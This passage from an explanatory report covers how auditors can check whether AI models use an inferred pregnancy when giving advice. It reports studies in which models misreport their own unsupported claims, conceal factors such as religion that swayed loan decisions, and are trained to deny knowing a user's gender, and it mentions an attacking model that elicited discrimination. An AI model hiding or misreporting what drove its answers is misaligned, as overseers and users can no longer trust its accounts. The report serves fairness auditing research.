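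The woman's history might therefore make the assistant cautious only because it is about health. Under the definition of proxy use, that could still count as using her pregnancy if the topic correlates strongly enough with pregnancy. To test whether the caution comes from the topic or from a guess that the user is pregnant, the auditor could add a history in which she asks the same questions but explains that they are for her sister. If the advice is just as cautious, the topic is a likely cause, although the assistant may also have failed to correct its guess after her explanation.

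An auditor also cannot simply swap the user's gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender-swap audit of emergency medicine, excluded pregnancy-related cases because the swapped patient would be implausible.

### Inspecting and removing an internal signal

Comparing answers shows whether the advice changed in the situations tested, but a model that passes may still give biased answers in others. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined mortgage decisions by open models whose outputs were equal across demographic groups. Altering the models' internal representation of an applicant's group could still change the decision. An attacking model also found prompts that led the models to discriminate against applicants with names associated with Black people, even though the prompts contained no explicit instruction to do so.

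Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked such internal signals to a model's answers. They tested five open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-4o wrote matched pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and the other contained neutral phrases instead. Both ended with a request for five films.

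The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, in the layers that best accounted for the difference between the two versions. They measured the strength of the signal as

‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(question alone)‖

A is the list of activations, and the double bars stand for its overall size. A stronger signal generally went with a larger change in the recommended films, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for cues associated with Asian users in Llama 3 8B. For cues associated with White users, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations, the correlation with how different the films were was at most 0.34.

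Next, the researchers tried to remove the signal. They averaged the differences in activations over many conversations to get a direction for each trait, then subtracted the part of the model's activations along that direction while it wrote its answer. They tested this on three of the models, in conversations that combined cues for two traits. At the highest strength, the subtraction suppressed the trait's influence on Qwen3-8B's recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as telling the model to ignore demographics. With Mistral 7B, that instruction sometimes strengthened the influence. Removing the signal lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points.

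It was harder to remove one trait's influence without affecting the other's. Films associated with the targeted trait became significantly rarer in seven of the 18 combinations of models and traits, and the other trait's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. With Mistral, removing the gender signal cut the share of films associated with a gender by 17 percentage points and hardly affected the share associated with race. With Qwen3-8B, removing the race signal from conversations that also contained age cues reduced the shares of films associated with race and with age.

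An auditor could apply this method to the promotion. If removing the difference between the folic acid history and the neutral one makes the assistant recommend applying more often, that difference was influencing its advice. This is stronger evidence of use than finding that the model represents a pregnancy. But the difference might reflect the topic of folic acid rather than pregnancy, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. They also cannot tell whether the method removes the information or only hides its effects. They recommend it for diagnosis, not as a ready-made fix for unfairness, partly because some adaptation is useful, such as suggesting suitable films to a child.

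### Records of what reached the prompt

A provider can log which memory entries, old messages and documents the software added to each prompt. If the log is complete and neither it nor the current conversation contains anything that points to a pregnancy, the pregnancy cannot have affected the answer. This makes logs a good check on compartments and filters. But if the prompt included the user's old questions about folic acid, the log shows only that the model could have used them. To find out whether it did, the provider can run the request many times with and without those questions and compare the answers.

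Logs are more useful if each entry records where it came from. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles whose entries include their source, the system's confidence in them, how long they apply and what they may be used for. An entry could then read "possibly pregnant, inferred from three questions, health only". If that entry appeared in the prompt for a question about a promotion, software could flag the breach. The woman's original questions would need the same labels.

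In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found good reason to separate what users state from what a model guesses. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for personal texts, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked 143,616 claims in the answers. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims had no support in the three facts or rested only on a stereotype. The rate was 27% for choosing a birthday gift and 58% for describing a home. A model can hardly describe an unseen home without inventing details, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

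In a small pilot with two invented people, the researchers also had each model maintain a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It still included "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described their first leisure trip to a big city. The researchers had told the models to keep earlier attributes, which partly explains the growth, but a log of such a memory would contain many guesses that look like facts.

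### The model's own account

The simplest check is to ask the assistant whether the pregnancy affected its advice. Sun and colleagues tested a related ability by asking each model to find the unsupported claims in its own answers. Qwen3-8B reported 13% where the judge found 49%, and Kimi K2.5 reported 58% where the judge found 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60). With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06).

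Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had an above-average share of unsupported claims and the other a below-average share, models' self-checks ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A provider could use self-checks to choose which answers to inspect, but a buyer should not use them to decide which assistant is safest. The study tested whether models recognise unsupported claims, and a model that can do this may still be unable to tell what influenced its advice.

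*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on that question. The study looked for factors that changed models' decisions without appearing as reasons in their written reasoning. When a sentence about religion was varied in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the level of debt an insurmountable concern in one and acceptable in the other. An assistant could use the woman's eight months in her post as a stated reason in the same way.

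A developer can train a model to deny knowing something that it uses in its answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice that fitted the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. One of the most effective ways to uncover the secret was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Ordinary chat windows do not allow this. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to deny what it knew, the experiment does not show how common such denial is.

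Self-reports are more useful if the auditor can test them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns explanations of a model's behaviour into predictions about how editing the prompt would change that behaviour, then compares them with the measured result. An auditor could ask the assistant whether it would still have recommended waiting without the folic acid questions, then check the answer by removing them. The paper counts a change only if it exceeds 30 percentage points, so an auditor would need a much lower threshold to catch the 10-point shift in the example above.

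### Who can run each check

| Check | What it needs | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Test accounts or a programming interface, and thousands of answers | Researchers, regulators and companies |
| Inspecting activations | The model's internal numbers | The provider, or anyone if the model is open |
| Reading logs | Records of each prompt | The provider, and regulators on demand |
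| Asking the assistant | A chat window | Anyone |

The woman could ask her question once with memory and once without, but in the example above, even the assistant that ignored the pregnancy would give two different verdicts 37.5% of the time. She could also run her chat history through a tool like the one by Monteiro and colleagues. This would show her that her questions point to a pregnancy, but not whether her assistant had inferred the pregnancy or used that inference.

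Researchers can get thousands of answers through a programming interface, but the product itself may answer differently. Test accounts on the real product are slower and may breach its terms of use. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) suggests having AI agents run the accounts, so that each account behaves identically while the auditor changes what the platform knows about its user. This is harder with an assistant, because it learns about the user from the same messages that make up the account's behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues note that companies generally let outside auditors see only the inputs and outputs of unreleased models, not their activations.

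The law gives regulators much more access than it gives researchers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to hand over any information it needs for an investigation, audit the company and inspect its equipment. That should cover logs and internal test results. A user can obtain her own data, as the 80 ChatGPT users did, but she cannot make the company repeat her question 2,000 times. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, so it helps only if an assistant counts as one. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, to check that providers meet their obligations or to investigate systemic risks. None of these laws gives an independent researcher a general right to inspect an assistant's activations or the prompts behind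 its answers.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents when it investigates deceptive practices. If a provider publicly promises not to use health information in career advice, breaking that promise could count as deception. Without such a promise, a regulator would have much less to enforce.

### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit with invented histories has the major advantage of needing no sensitive data about real people, because the auditor decides which imaginary user is pregnant. However, it cannot show how often the problem occurs in real use, because someone would have to know which real users are pregnant.

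A company could infer which users are pregnant from their conversations, but then it would be creating the list that an inference limit is meant to prevent. The list would also contain wrong guesses, which would make the comparison between pregnant users and others less accurate. Volunteers who report their own traits are a better source, and Neplenbroek and colleagues used two existing collections of this kind. But people who agree to disclose a pregnancy and share their chats may differ from those who don't, and studying a rare trait requires many volunteers.

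The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive ("special-category") data to test for bias and correct it if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. An assistant that advises employees is probably not a high-risk system under the act, though the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend the exception to other AI systems. Without the exception, a provider would most likely need explicit consent to test with such data.

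Logs can also expose private information. If a log shows that the prompt included a user's folic acid questions when she asked about a promotion, the log is evidence of a pregnancy. A provider can reduce this risk by logging a reference number for each item instead of its text, and by deleting the log when the user deletes the conversation. Deleting the log also destroys the evidence she would need to complain about the advice later, so users should be able to keep a copy.

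### Why disclosure limits are easier to check

An auditor can often check a disclosure limit just by reading the output, without a second user history, repeated runs or access to the model. A pregnant woman, for example, can check whether a letter to her employer mentions her pregnancy before she sends it. Even a thorough audit of a use limit shows only how often a trait changes advice overall, and can rarely prove that pregnancy decided the answer a particular woman received.

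The advantage shrinks when a reader can deduce the trait from clues, such as a request to avoid flights after a certain month. Huang and colleagues needed a second model to detect such leaks. If the clues are statistical patterns that appear only across many answers, an auditor has to collect answers with and without the trait, as when checking a use limit.
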